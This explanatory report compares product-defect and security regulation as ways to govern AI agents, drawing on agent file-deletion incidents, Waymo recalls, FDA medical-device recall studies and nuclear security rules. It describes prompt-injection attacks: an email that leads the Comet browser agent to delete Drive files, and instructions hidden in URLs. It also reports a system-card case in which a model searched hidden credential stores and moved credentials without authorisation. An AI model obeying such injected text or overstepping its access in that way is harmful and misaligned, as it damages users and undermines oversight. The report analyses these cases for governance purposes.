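# Product-defect regulation and security regulation as models for governing AI agents

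## What are the two kinds of regulation, and what are they being applied to?

Product-defect regulation and security regulation are two ways governments control dangerous technology. Product-defect regulation requires makers to keep faults rare, report those that appear, and repair or recall the product. Security regulation aims to stop people who mean to do harm. Regulators work out who might attack and how, then set rules on access, screening and testing. Aviation has been subject to both for decades. In late 2026 lawmakers are applying both to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions.

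Two cases of deleted files show how the approaches differ. In July 2026 the AI investor Matt Shumer reported that an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model had deleted most of the files in his Mac's home directory during a clean-up task, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI called this kind of deletion an "honest mistake" in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). Sottiaux said that the model had usually tried to point the system variable that holds the home directory's location to a temporary folder, and had then deleted the real home directory.

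Security researchers at Straiker STAR Labs had shown another route to the same loss in December 2025. They targeted Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, which was connected to a user's Gmail and Google Drive. A stranger sends the user an email that politely asks the reader to tidy the Drive and delete certain files. When the user tells the agent to check the inbox and finish any organising tasks, it treats the email as routine housekeeping and deletes the files without asking (The Hacker News, 2025).

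An agent might delete its owner's files by mistake or because a stranger emailed it instructions to do so. The owner loses the same files either way, and requiring confirmation before each deletion would help in both cases, but the other useful duties differ. A regulator trying to prevent mistakes would want the maker to measure before release how often the agent destroys data, ship it with safer settings, and use the first complaints to develop a fix for everyone. Complaints are much less useful against malicious emails, because the sender can reword the message once the fix is out. Someone has to work out in advance what a stranger could make the agent do, and ensure that incoming messages carry no authority to delete anything.

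### What counts as an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and changing things outside itself, with limited human approval along the way. The law has no settled definition. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, does not define "agent". *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a literature review, cites a working definition from Singapore, which covers systems that plan across multiple steps to achieve specified objectives.

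Researchers' definitions of an AI agent are mostly consistent. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) stresses that agents pursue complex goals independently, with limited oversight. Nannini and colleagues list five traits: an agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls outside tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each, changes the world outside itself, and adjusts its plan based on the results. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) perhaps describes the division of labour most clearly, with the user setting the goal and the AI determining the means.

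Tool use is the most obvious of several features of agents that matter for regulation. An agent with access to email, payments or a file system can act on its own errors, whereas a chatbot only produces text that a person still has to act on.

Agents also work in many steps, and the language model chooses each one during the run. Two runs of the same agent on the same task may therefore take different paths, as *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) explains. Whether a step is acceptable can depend on the steps before it. Reading a customer's record may be fine, and so may emailing an outsider, but sending the email right after reading the record may be a leak. A tester who checks each action separately will miss this.

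People tend to approve fewer of an agent's actions individually as they gain experience with it. Anthropic examined millions of interactions with its models, and Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users shift towards approving actions automatically and that the longest sessions run for more than forty minutes. These users also interrupt the agent more often when something looks odd, so they are still supervising it. But they can only interrupt harm that is slow enough to notice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment summarised by the law blog Inside Privacy, warns that autonomy makes it harder for people to step in before a failure does damage.

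AI products also change through updates. On 6 August 2026 OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT, while users of Codex, its coding agent, stayed on the July version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) distinguishes the two versions by month. A regulator that had approved "GPT-5.6 Sol" in July would have had to decide whether the August model was the same product. Even without a new version, an agent's behaviour may drift as it accumulates interactions.

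Finally, everyone on a given version runs a copy of the same model, so every copy has the same flaws. Ticong (2026) reported in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* that by 15 July, six days after OpenAI published its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, three developers had described separate losses of files or live data. Shared flaws are easier to repair because one update can reach every user, but they also help attackers, since an email that fools one copy has a good chance of fooling the rest.

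### Safety and security

Engineers in older industries separate safety, which concerns accidents, from security, which concerns attacks. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes to detect changes caused by noise. A checksum doesn't protect against a person who makes the same change on purpose, because that person can compute a matching checksum for the altered text. To detect deliberate changes, the sender needs to attach an authentication code computed with a secret key.

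*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) brought the distinction between safety and security to AI from fields such as aviation. In aviation, safety governance covers standards for aircraft and procedures for operating them, while security governance covers passenger screening and reinforced cockpit doors, and the two require different expertise. The paper defines safety as preventing harm that a system might inflict on the world around it, and security as protecting the system itself from malicious outsiders.

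They also describe a difference in the mathematics. Let L be the harm done, θ the design choices that the developer controls, and x the situation the system meets. The two problems are then:

- Safety: choose θ to minimise the average of L(θ, x), where x comes from ordinary use.
- Security: choose θ to minimise the maximum of L(θ, x), where an attacker picks x.

If ordinary use triggers a failure once in a million tasks, an agent that performs a million tasks a day will fail about once a day, and a regulator can reasonably ask whether that is rare enough. But an attacker who controls the trigger can cause the failure every time, so the average rate in ordinary use does not measure the risk from an attack.

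Measurements on agents show the same gap. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) ran agents on a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Replacing the older model GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a security or safety rule from 52% to 20%. That is a large improvement in the failure rate, but it leaves open whether somebody could still cause a forbidden action at will. Hong and colleagues argue that a company worried about a single leaked patient database needs certain actions ruled out, and that training a better model cannot guarantee this.

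Lin and colleagues build on the 2024 paper but distinguish safety from security by intent. They define AI safety as the property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes, and AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. The two schemes classify most cases the same way but differ on ones like the email to Comet. For Qi and colleagues, that case involves both, since the attacker compromises the agent (security) and the user then loses files (safety). Read literally, Lin and colleagues' definitions make it only a security matter, because somebody intended the loss. But Lin and colleagues don't apply their definitions consistently. They call the crash of a hijacked car a "safety failure", which fits Qi and colleagues' definition better than their own.

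The two papers also treat misuse differently. Qi and colleagues count a model's help to a criminal as a safety problem, because the harm falls on the outside world, and count protecting the model's refusals against trickery as a security problem. Lin and colleagues classify misuse by the user's purpose, so a patient relying on a chatbot's wrong medical advice is a safety problem, while an attacker manipulating the chatbot into writing malicious code is a security problem.

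Defining the terms by intent suits regulators better because existing duties already divide along that line, but when files vanish, people may not yet know the cause. Hong and colleagues give the example of a company rule that refunds above $50 require approval. An attacker could break that rule, or someone could break it by honest mistake. They decline to sort rules into safety and security because the same rule often guards against both. That is a good reason not to write every rule twice, but a weaker reason to treat the causes alike, because preventing them takes different work.

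Rules written for accidents do not reliably cover attacks. American medical device makers already had to follow a framework for managing safety risks, but the Food and Drug Administration still issued guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and Congress passed a law on it in 2022. Qi and colleagues saw a similar gap among AI developers. In one 2023 technical report on a language model, they counted 299 matches for "safety" and five for "security", and none of the five concerned attacks on the model.

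### Four kinds of failure

Two categories are too few for agents, because the person giving the orders may be the one with bad intentions, and an agent may disobey its instructions even when nobody is attacking it.

A fault is an error in ordinary use. In February 2026 Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent to organise a family member's desktop and delete temporary Office files. According to Davidov's account in the AI Incident Database, the agent deleted a folder with roughly 15 years of family photos, which Apple support later helped to recover.

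In an attack on the agent, an outsider turns a working agent against its user. The usual method is prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent reads so that it follows the outsider's instructions. For instance, the security company Cato Networks hid instructions after the "#" in a genuine website's address, and AI browsers carried them out. The email to Comet, which relied on polite wording, also fits this definition, though The Hacker News does not call it prompt injection.

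Misuse is harm to a third party caused by a user who directs a working agent to a harmful end, such as a criminal who has a coding agent write malware. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word similarly, for the intentional use of AI to cause harm or commit crimes.

A misaligned action is a harmful action that an agent chooses while pursuing its task, against what its developer or user intended and with no outside attacker involved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers the model's tests and risks, describes one. A user had asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep a data pipeline running, and a remote job could not read its files. The model searched hidden stores of login credentials, copied some of the credentials to the remote machine and restarted the job. The user had not authorised it to find or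 move credentials.

OpenAI's system card has separate evaluations for accidental destruction of data, jailbreaks (prompts with which users try to get harmful help), prompt injection and misaligned behaviour. The methods differ roughly as one would expect from the mathematics. OpenAI reports the worst case across attack strategies for jailbreaks, and estimates how often misaligned behaviour occurs in simulated everyday work.

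It is disputed whether misaligned action is a kind of fault or a security threat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups unreliability and possible loss of control under "malfunctions", apart from malicious use, according to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development institute. Qi and colleagues and Lin and colleagues also classify misaligned action as a safety problem. Qi and colleagues called such risks speculative in 2024, but by August 2026 OpenAI was writing about a real incident in which agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed". The company called for better security safeguards as well as better alignment. An agent that works around access controls resembles an intruder more than a broken part, yet the adversaries that Lin and colleagues list are all people or organisations: hackers, criminal groups, state-sponsored actors and malicious insiders.

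The line between misaligned behaviour and ordinary faults is also unclear, even within one company. The system card counts deleting cloud data without the user's approval as misaligned behaviour. In its example, a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines, but GPT-5.6 Sol could not find them and deleted three others without asking. A week later, Sottiaux called the deletion of the home directories an honest mistake.

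Both labels can be right. In the home directories, the command destroyed something other than what the agent was trying to remove. With the virtual machines, the agent removed the ones it had chosen, but it had no permission to choose them. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the agent was trying to do. OpenAI judges this from the model's written reasoning, but Reed and colleagues warn that such explanations need not be true.

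### Providers and deployers

The AI Act's names for the companies involved are "provider" and "deployer". A provider makes an AI model or system available, and a deployer is the organisation that puts it to use. With agents there are often two providers. If a bank buys a customer-service agent from a software firm that built it on OpenAI's model, then OpenAI is the model provider, the software firm is the system provider and the bank is the deployer. (Usage varies: Reed and colleagues call the firm in the middle the deployer and the bank the user.)

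No one in this chain sees the whole risk. Reed and colleagues write that a model's developer knows its limitations but not how people will use it, while the business using it may never hear of those limitations. The July deletions show how responsibility can shift between them. Sottiaux first explained that the users had given the agent full access and run it without a sandbox, a sealed-off area that limits what a program can touch. OpenAI also accepted that the deletions should not happen even with those settings, and promised extra safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*.

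Under product-defect rules, the regulator counts failures in ordinary use, the provider has to correct them, and the public normally hears about them through a recall or an incident report. Under security rules, the regulator looks for the worst an attacker could achieve, and deployers also have to control access. Details may stay secret because sharing them could expose weaknesses, which is the reason Qi and colleagues give for American reluctance to share nuclear security techniques abroad.

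## How does product-defect regulation work?

Product-defect regulation covers a product from its design until long after its sale. A regulator sets safety standards, the maker shows that the product meets them, and sales begin. Makers and users report failures, and analysts look for patterns in the reports. A pattern that amounts to a defect leads to a recall. People injured by the product can also sue for compensation.

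### From standards to recall

Safety standards turn a broad demand for safety into something a tester can measure. In the United States, the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards set performance requirements for brakes, airbags and other equipment. Rule-makers usually write a standard after seeing the hazard, so new kinds of products often reach the market before any standard covers them.

In a conformity assessment, the maker or an outside body checks that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale. American car makers certify their own vehicles, without advance approval from the vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does review many medical devices before sale, mostly through a route called 510(k), in which the maker argues that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already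 on the market. European Union law mixes self-assessment with checks by outside bodies, including for some AI systems.

Even a strict check will miss rare faults. If a product fails with probability p on each use, the chance that it survives n test uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see no failures can be 95% confident only that p is below about 3/n, the value at which the chance of seeing no failures falls to 5%. Showing that a product fails less than once in a million uses therefore takes about three million uses without a failure, and the test uses have to resemble real ones.

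Regulators also rely on post-market surveillance, the collection and analysis of data on failures after sale. Car makers send NHTSA regular counts of complaints, injury claims and warranty repairs. A 2021 NHTSA order also requires companies that run driverless cars to report crashes. In January 2026 a report under this order led the agency to investigate Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, after one of its cars struck and injured a child, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

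Analysts then compare the number of failures with the amount of use. Twenty complaints would be alarming for a vehicle model that has covered a million miles but unremarkable for one that has covered ten billion. Analysts also look for changes in the failure rate over time, since a jump after a new version is released is a strong clue to the cause.

US law requires a recall if a vehicle violates a safety standard or has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety. In a 1975 case about wheels on General Motors trucks, a federal appeals court held that a vehicle has a defect if it suffers a significant number of failures in normal operation. The number only has to be more than trivial, and it includes failures caused by foreseeable owner abuse. A maker therefore can't avoid a recall just by showing that owners overloaded their trucks, if it should have expected them to.

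NHTSA investigates a possible defect with a preliminary evaluation, then an engineering analysis if the evidence warrants it. It can eventually order a recall, but manufacturers usually start one before that. A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within days, notify the owners, and repair the vehicle, replace it, or refund the price. The repair for a software defect is often a remote update.

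### Defects and liability

A recall protects people who will use the product in future. People it has already hurt can seek compensation under product liability law, in which courts have defined defects in more detail. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of US law that many courts follow, distinguishes manufacturing, design and warning defects.

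A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in one brake hose out of ten thousand. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, so every unit has it. A warning defect is the maker's failure to give instructions or warnings that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Copies of a program are normally identical, so a harmful error in software is usually a design defect.

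Courts have two main tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. This works well for a toaster that catches fire, but less well for a complicated new product, because consumers may have no clear idea how safe it should be. Consumers may also expect too little safety, so a maker could escape liability for a well-known danger that would be cheap to remove.

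Under the risk-utility test, the injured person generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. The existing design is defective, roughly, if C < ΔP × L, where C is the extra cost of the alternative, including any loss of usefulness, ΔP is the reduction in the probability of an injury, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a guard adds $10 to the cost of a saw and cuts the chance of a $100,000 injury from three in 10,000 to one in 10,000. The guard prevents $20 of expected harm for $10, so a saw without it has a defective design. Courts rarely do this calculation literally, but they do weigh these factors. The test gives a clearer answer than the consumer-expectations test, but it requires expert evidence that an injured person may struggle to afford.

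A maker can be liable for an injury under either negligence or strict liability. In a negligence case, the injured person must prove that the maker failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, they need only prove that the product was defective when it left the maker's hands and that the defect caused the injury, so the maker has to pay even if it took every precaution. California's Supreme Court adopted strict liability for products in 1963, in a case about a home power tool, reasoning that makers should bear the cost of these injuries because the people injured are powerless to protect themselves.

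Strict liability makes the most difference for manufacturing defects. A cracked hose is defective no matter how good the factory's inspections were. Liability for design defects is less strict, because a court that asks whether a reasonable alternative existed comes close to asking whether the designers were negligent. This matters for software because so many of its defects are in the design. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive nonetheless explicitly applies strict liability to software, while American lawmakers and courts are still deciding how far to do so.

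### Waymo's school-bus recall

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, since children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for school buses but drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form on which Waymo reported the defect, explains that Waymo had designed its software to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the program predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off to clear the road.

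Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case, on 22 September. No crash had occurred, so the order on crash reports did not alert NHTSA to the problem. The agency learned of it from a media report about a Waymo in Atlanta that had stopped for a school bus, also on 22 September, and then driven around the front of it near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October based on that single report. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency reasoned that there had probably been other similar incidents, because Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week.

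Waymo was already investigating a rise in such events, and its engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October a company committee approved an update outside the normal release schedule, and Waymo installed it on all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December the company's Safety Board reviewed the evidence, including how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided to recall the vehicles. Waymo's report, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles and estimated that 100% of them had the defect. It listed 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Waymo left blank the fields for naming a federal standard that the vehicles had violated, so the recall was based only on the defect.

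The repair was thus complete before the recall officially began, and Waymo had no owners to notify because it owned every car. The recall still put a description of the fault and its cause on the public record and gave NHTSA a specific remedy to check later.

To check Waymo's account, NHTSA sent the company twelve sets of questions on 3 December in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It asked for every related complaint, lawsuit and citation from the past three years, video of each incident, and a history of relevant design changes since March 2020. It also asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to calculate a failure rate from the number of incidents. NHTSA warned that failing to respond could cost up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million.

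Waymo's cars kept illegally passing school buses after the software update. On 20 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, wrote to Waymo that it had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) reports that five of these came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. In one of the five, a student was still in the road. Some of those cars may not yet have had the new software, because the installation took until 17 November, but that cannot explain the violations in the new year. School Transportation News reported that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January.

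One of the January cases would have looked to a bystander like the same dangerous behaviour as in September, but it had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, described it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January a Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up students. The car's software then sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The November update would not have prevented this, because it concerned how the software clears the way for priority vehicles.

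Whether the fault "recurred" therefore depends on how one defines it. Waymo's recall report defined it as a specific software flaw, which the update may well have fixed. The school district cared about cars passing buses, whatever the cause. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether an earlier remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query is meant to establish their causes and is not a finding against Waymo. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) on the website Bot Mutiny. That would suggest later changes helped, but a year after the recall NHTSA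 has not yet decided whether the remedy worked.

Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers is hard here. Five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January, so Waymo might reasonably argue that its cars do this less often than people do. But Pickford, a school police official, said in the Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas the Waymos "were not learning". A ticket for one Waymo does not affect how any of them drive until the company changes the software. A successful change corrects thousands of cars within days, faster than tickets could correct as many human drivers.

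### Medical AI and checks before sale

Waymo put its August release on the road without NHTSA's approval. The FDA has authorised hundreds of medical devices that use AI, and the evidence behind them varies a lot, so they give some indication of whether checks before sale would catch more faults.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Makers had recalled 43 of them, or 4.8%. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days, about 15 months.

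Makers recalled 2.6% of devices with a published clinical performance study, which tests how well a device works in a clinical setting, and 7.8% of devices without one. Clinical testing may not explain the whole difference, because the groups differ in other ways. For instance, makers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware and only 2.1% of those that were software alone. When Ren and colleagues fitted a statistical model to separate these influences, the gap shrank. For a typical device with no reported problems, they estimated a 3.7% chance of recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. The uncertainty ranges around the two figures overlap almost completely.

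An earlier study of 950 devices, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), found a stronger link. It estimated that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation, after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and clearance period. It also found that 43% of recalls came within a year of FDA clearance, about double the share for all 510(k) devices. The 510(k) route does not require makers to test a device on patients in advance, and Lee and colleagues suspect that it misses faults that show up early in use.

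Together, the two studies make a reasonable case for more testing before sale, though neither can show how many recalls it would prevent. Lee and colleagues also propose an alternative, a clearance that expires unless the maker supplies confirming data. This seems a good fit for software. A maker could start selling on moderate evidence but would have to keep collecting more, and ordinary use reveals rare faults that no affordable trial would find.

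An approval that covered only a product's first version would miss faults introduced later. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* identifies software changes as a notable cause of recalls, and Waymo's school-bus fault also came with an update.

A low recall share also does not prove that the devices are safe. About half of the recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' sample had no matching entry in either the FDA's adverse-event database or European regulators' published safety notices, so evidently only some reports of harm reach the public databases. Lee and colleagues could count only the software updates that makers had labelled as recalls, so a company that repairs a fault without announcing it looks better in these figures than one that announces it.

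### Conditions for the method to work

Product-defect regulation needs a product with clear boundaries, so that everyone knows which units have a fault and what to repair. Waymo could identify the exact range of software releases and the vehicles that ran them. But the January incident involved a worker in Michigan as well as a car in Texas. NHTSA had already defined the system under investigation to include anything "on or off the vehicle" that contributed to the driving.

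A failure rate also means little unless the product has many comparable uses. Stopped school buses are much alike, so it makes sense to count how often a car meets one and how often it drives past without stopping. If every task is different, a low failure rate on past tasks is weaker evidence about the next one.

Product-defect regulation works only if people notice the harm and trace it to the product. Waymo's cars record video, and the Austin bus had cameras that photograph vehicles passing its stop arm. Few products leave such good evidence. When a diagnostic program misses a tumour, the patient gets sicker, but the same happens when a tumour is too small for anyone to see. Unless someone compares many patients, nobody may suspect the program.

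Product-defect regulation works only if an identifiable maker can correct the fault. Waymo is an unusually simple case because it develops the driving software, owns the cars and runs the taxi service. When several companies supply parts of a product, the one that receives the complaints may be unable to repair the part that failed.

Finally, a fix has to last. Replacing a faulty brake hose removes the defect, but Waymo's cars had trouble with closed freeway lanes twice in one year. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events in April and May 2026 in which Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones. Waymo took the cars off freeways, improved the software's recognition of such zones, and had updated the whole driverless fleet by 29 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more incidents in closed lanes between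 1 October and 9 November. California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles.

At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a software remedy and keeping its cars off freeways nationwide. It had used a similar temporary restriction in April, after finding that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and the agency's recall notice (2026) describe how the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while engineers worked on that fault. Restrictions like these cost the company business and don't fix the fault, but they can reduce the danger before anyone knows how to fix it.

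## How does security regulation work?

Security regulation consists of rules on access, screening and testing, all based on a hypothetical attacker. A site's operator builds defences designed to stop that attacker, and testers stage attacks to see whether the defences work. Regulators keep most of the results confidential, and separate rules control who may obtain the technology. American nuclear power plants are subject to all of these measures.

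### The threat model

A threat model is a written statement of who might attack, with what means and for what purpose. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, has had one in its regulations since 1979. The NRC's version, called the design basis threat, describes the attacker a plant must be able to defeat.

The public version of the NRC's design basis threat describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or be killed and may have help from an insider. It covers attacks by land, by water or over the internet, but not by air, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations*. The number of attackers, their weapons and the size of their bombs appear only in restricted documents, according to the NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2005).

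Security designers prepare for the worst case, but no defence can survive every possible attack, so the design basis threat limits the attacks they must plan for. A plant's owner must be able to defeat the worst attack within those limits but has no duty to repel a stronger one.

*Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the NRC revised those limits after the attacks of September 11, 2001. NRC analysts searched intelligence reports to find which groups had used a given weapon, how often, in what kind of country, and how well guarded the targets were. They based the number of attackers on the size of most known terrorist cells, and the size of the vehicle bomb on past bombings.

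The analysts then showed a draft to the nuclear industry, which objected that some weapons would be too expensive to defend against. The analysts dropped certain weapons from their recommendations. NRC officials attributed this to further study of the intelligence, but GAO thought the process made it look as if the industry's budget had influenced the recommendations. The NRC's commissioners also left out two weapons that the analysts thought terrorists could plausibly use, because they judged it unreasonable to expect private guards to defend against them. GAO accepted that commissioners could make such judgments, but criticised them for having no explicit criteria.

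A design basis threat reflects both a forecast of likely attacks and a decision about who pays to defend against them. Since 1967, NRC rules have excused plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States", leaving that defence to the government. Officials traced the provision to fears of a Cuban attack on a plant in Florida.

### Protection sized to the threat

The plant's owner writes a security plan for defeating the design basis threat, and the NRC has to approve it. The plan combines sensors, barriers and armed guards so that the guards can get into position before attackers reach the reactor's safety equipment. Suppose attackers need eight minutes after the first alarm to reach that equipment, and the guards need five minutes to get into position. The guards have three minutes to spare. A barrier that delays the attackers by another two minutes helps as much as stationing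 the guards two minutes closer. But if the sensor misses the attackers, they may reach the equipment before the guards know about the attack.

The owner decides what to guard by identifying "target sets", which are minimum combinations of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. If either of two pumps can cool the core, attackers have to disable both, so guards can prevent core damage by protecting one.

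Safety engineers at the same plant look for the same combinations but use them differently. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 25 years, and each of its two backup generators fails to start once in 50 attempts. If the failures are independent, the plant will lose both outside power and its generators with a frequency of

(1/25) × (1/50) × (1/50) = 1/62,500 per year.

Engineers add up the likelihoods of hundreds of these sequences, allowing for events such as floods that could disable both generators at once. The NRC's benchmark is that serious damage to the core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation.

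An attacker can cut the power line and blow up both generators in the same attack, so the probability of losing all three is not the product of their separate failure probabilities. The likelihood of an attack is also hard to estimate, because attackers may choose a target for its weak defenses, and GAO found that intelligence about threats to nuclear plants in particular was very limited. The NRC instead assumes that the attack happens and asks whether the guards would stop it.

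The NRC doesn't quantify the required confidence either. Its rules have long demanded "high assurance" of protection. In June 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* proposed changing this to "reasonable assurance", the term the agency uses for safety. The NRC explained that its commissioners had decided in 2016 that the two terms meant the same in practice and that security rules should not aim for zero risk.

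The June proposal would also tie protection more closely to risk. Current rules require at least ten armed responders at each plant, but under the proposal owners would work out their own minimum. Spent fuel stored away from an operating reactor could come under lighter rules that do not require defence against the design basis threat. A plant would be exempt from most of the physical security rules if its owner showed that no attacker within the design basis threat could cause a large enough release of radiation, even if no guards or operators intervened.

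The NRC estimates that these and related changes would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how it discounts future savings. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the NRC, objects to the new definition of success. In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026), he writes that under this definition, guards could fail to prevent a meltdown as severe as Three Mile Island's in 1979 without the NRC counting it as radiological sabotage, because the radiation dose to the public would be too low.

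### Screening people

Fences do little against insiders, so employers at nuclear plants check workers' identity, credit and criminal record and have them take a psychological assessment before they can enter sensitive areas without an escort. Supervisors then watch them for worrying behaviour.

Government employees and contractors who handle secrets need a security clearance, which the government grants after investigating whether a person can be trusted with sensitive access. In the United States, applicants first fill out a long questionnaire about their homes, jobs, money, foreign contacts and drug use. Investigators compare the answers with official records and, for higher clearances, interview people who know the applicant. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95% of federal background investigations, according to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances*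 (2025).

In the next step, adjudication, an official weighs the findings against 13 published guidelines on matters such as debt and foreign influence. The official does not require a spotless record, and an old debt that has been repaid counts less against the applicant than a new one the applicant has hidden.

Many people start work before this decision. About 80% of the workers agencies vet can start after a preliminary check of their forms, fingerprints and a few important records, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, which covers clearances and other federal vetting. Full investigations for the highest-risk posts took an average of 60 days in the spring of 2026, down from 157, but these figures exclude the slowest 10% of cases.

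Clearance holders used to be reinvestigated only every five or ten years, so someone who fell into debt or met a foreign recruiter could have years to do damage before the next check. Continuous vetting has largely replaced these reinvestigations. Computers regularly search criminal, financial and other records and send an alert when they find a possible problem. Defense One (2025) reported that the government had enrolled about four million clearance holders by December 2024.

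But someone still has to look into the alerts. Cases awaiting further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council. ExecutiveGov reported that unresolved alerts kept some contractors' employees from moving to new positions.

Insider-threat programmes monitor how people use their access. A 2011 presidential order requires them at federal agencies with classified computer networks. Analysts combine logs of computer activity with personnel records and reports from colleagues. They might notice, for example, that an employee has started printing documents unrelated to their job. This part of the system would be the easiest to extend to AI agents, because agents leave logs but have no debts or neighbours for a background check to examine.

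Nobody knows how often clearance decisions are wrong. Officials can't count the spies they miss, and they can't find out whether the people they refused would have kept the secrets. GAO put the clearance process on its list of high-risk government programmes in 2018, partly because the government had no measures of the quality of investigations. Even administrative figures, such as processing times and numbers of clearance holders, are unreliable. GAO checked 305 of these statistics from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 and found 63% of them inaccurate or incomplete.

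Screening for rare traits also produces many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 employees are spies, and a test catches 8 of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The test will flag about 500 loyal employees, so an employee who fails it has less than a 2% chance of being a spy. A higher threshold for flagging someone would clear most of the 500 but miss more spies.

The National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, examined this trade-off in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It warned that agencies using the polygraph might have to stall the careers of many loyal employees to improve their chance of catching one threat. The council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for screening employees, according to the National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002). The test works better for investigating a known crime, where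 examiners can ask about a specific event.

### Limits on access

A clearance only makes a person eligible to see secrets. To see a particular document, they must also have a "need to know", meaning that their work requires it. Nuclear plants similarly require separate permission to enter the vital areas, which contain the most important equipment. These limits reduce the damage an untrustworthy person can do if the screening fails to catch them.

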